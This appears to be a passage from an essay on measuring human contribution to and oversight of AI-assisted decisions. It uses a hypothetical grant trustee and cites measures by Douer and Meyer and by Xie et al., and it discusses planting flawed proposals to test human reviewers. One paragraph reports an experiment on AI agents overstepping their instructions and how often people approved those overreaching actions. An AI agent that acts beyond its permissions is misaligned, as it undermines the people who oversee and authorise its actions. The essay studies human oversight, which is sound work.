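Suppose the AI recommends funding half of all applications, and Ana follows its advice 97% of the time, whether it recommends funding or refusal. The outcome has one bit of uncertainty, and 0.19 bits remain once the recommendation is known, so her share is 19%. If she followed its advice 61% of the time, her share would be 96%.

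In the coin-flip trial, the analysts ended up with the agent's preferred option 86% of the time. If that rate was the same for every option, the analysts' share was about 58%. This doesn't mean that they controlled 58% of the decisions, because about 72% of the decisions would have gone the other way if the coin had landed the other way.

Douer and Meyer apply their measure to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets. A human operator, who has independent evidence, always has the final say. Douer and Meyer assume that the operator is rational, knows how reliable the weapon is, and values each outcome as the weapon's designers do.

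| How well the weapon detects targets | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| Less than a third as well as the operator | Nearly 100% |
| As well as the operator, when both are poor at it | 60–80% |
| As well as the operator, when both are good at it | 40–60% |
| More than twice as well | Below 20% |
| More than three times as well | Close to 0 |

The operator's formal authority is the same in every row. It also makes no difference in the model whether the weapon waits for approval or fires unless the operator stops it, because the operator gets the same information either way. But if the operator and the designers disagree sharply about how bad it is to hit the wrong object, the operator has reason to rely on the weapon less. With a weapon three times as sensitive, a large enough disagreement raises the operator's share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%.

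Douer and Meyer conclude that putting a person in the loop doesn't guarantee that the person has much effect, and that calling the person responsible anyway may be unfair. This is a good warning about moral crumple zones, but a person's small share of the uncertainty doesn't rule out that the decision is their own, since Douer and Meyer's formula would give 100% to a trustee who ignored the AI and tossed a coin.

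Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, use information to measure how much of a text comes from the person. They calculate how improbable a language model finds the text *y*, with and without the person's input *x*:

Human contribution = [I(*y*) − I(*y* | *x*)] / I(*y*), where I(*y*) = −log p(*y*)

For example, if a letter contains 1,000 bits of information for a model that hasn't seen the prompt and 840 for one that has, the human contribution is 16%. In two real conversations with ChatGPT, the measure gave 92.86% for a request to edit or rewrite a text and 16.14% for a creative-writing request.

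The researchers also asked people to judge which of two texts contained more human contribution. The measure matched their judgments on 95.93% of 1,500 pairs. But the two texts in every pair differed by more than 0.1 on the measure, so the comparison left out the closest cases.

Ana's approval adds nothing to her score on this measure, because she gives it after the AI has written the text. A trustee who pasted in a predecessor's memo without reading it and asked the AI to polish it could score very highly. Xie and colleagues warn that selecting and editing AI text may be creative work, and they don't present their measure as a judgement about authorship.

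### The trustee who always agrees

Suppose the AI has learned Ana's values so well that it always proposes the grant she would have chosen. She reads each draft, checks the accounts, thinks about who else needs the money, and approves. Since she always says yes, her answers contain no information. If the AI also advised her on which applications to refuse, and she always agreed, her share would be zero under Douer and Meyer's formula.

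A trustee who approved every proposal without reading it would get the same figures. But Ana's grants express her values about as fully as any grants could, and it would be strange if they became less her own because the AI's drafts improved.

A proofreader who carefully reads a page with no mistakes returns it unchanged, and so does one who never looked at it. Their results would differ only if the page had contained a mistake. So asking whether Ana would have rejected a bad proposal is a better way to tell whether she is a rubber stamp.

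"Bad" here has to mean bad by Ana's own standards. If she cares most about people without insurance, she must be ready to reject a clinic because it turns them away, even if it treats more patients per dollar than any other. Someone who rejects every tenth draft to look diligent will stop a bad one only by luck.

The test depends on what Ana would have judged, which may differ from what would have happened. In the earlier Frankfurt-style example, a software fault would have paid the clinic even if she had pressed "reject". She still passes if she would have judged that the grant was wrong.

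People can also pass the test to different degrees. Ana might notice that the draft names the wrong clinic but miss a misleading count of its patients. The range of faults that would have changed her mind measures her contribution better than hours, words or bits, because it depends on how much of the grant she was judging. The foundation could set its threshold according to the stakes. For a $200 grant, it might be enough that she would notice the wrong charity's name, while for an $80,000 grant she should also notice the debts on page three.

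### Planting bad proposals

Nobody can observe what Ana would have done with a different draft, but the board could learn how she usually handles bad drafts by occasionally sending her one. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that AI companies do this for the decisions they reserve for people, by planting flawed proposals among those from their AI agents and measuring what share the staff override. A low share could mean that staff are rubber-stamping.

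Other industries run similar tests. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the US Transportation Security Administration projects fake weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray images, and that clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the testers already know. They found no published test of this kind for the people who review what AI companies' internal monitors flag.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment on AI agents that overstep their instructions, gives some idea of how people might do. Participants in the human-in-the-loop group approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions they were asked about (96 of 238), while participants who had written their own permission policies approved 66.8%. The higher rate doesn't show that writing a policy made people careless, because they were asked only about actions their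 policies hadn't already settled. The human-in-the-loop group did much better than Anthropic's testers, only 13.6% of whom blocked a dangerous command. The tasks were different, so a score on such a test depends on the planted flaw and the setting as well as on the person.

The board would also need to count how many sound drafts Ana rejects. If she rejected 80% of flawed drafts and 75% of sound ones, she would hardly be distinguishing between them. The board would need more than a handful of flawed drafts, too, because if she caught four out of five, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

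Pistillo and colleagues warn that these tests probably overstate how well people do in practice, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. This might partly benefit a foundation, since Ana has a reason to read every draft if she knows any of them could be planted. But she might read them only to spot the planted ones, and give no more thought to whether the foundation should fund clinics.

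A good average can't show whether a particular grant was Ana's own decision either. She might catch nine planted drafts out of ten and still have approved the clinic's grant without opening the draft. The test shows that she can judge drafts, but to know that she judged this one, the board would need other evidence, such as her notes or her calls to the clinic.

### When nothing is wrong with the proposal

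Planted flaws reveal little about choices with more than one defensible answer. Pistillo and colleagues cite the coin-flip trial as a reason to worry about people who ratify AI agents' proposals, but their test would not have detected what happened in that trial, because both options in each decision were defensible. An analyst could override every bad proposal and still let the agent make every judgement call. Ana could likewise catch every false figure without questioning the AI's standard.

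Ana could consistently approve a good draft for the clinic in March and an equally good one for the school in June if she preferred each to its fallback, so sending her both drafts wouldn't be enough to solve the board's problem. The board would learn more by asking her, before she saw any draft, which project she would fund if there were money for only one, and why. The AI could then argue for the other. If Ana kept her choice and could answer the AI's argument, that would be good evidence that the choice was hers. If she switched, the board would have to ask what had changed her mind, since she might have learned something about the other project or merely gone along with the AI.
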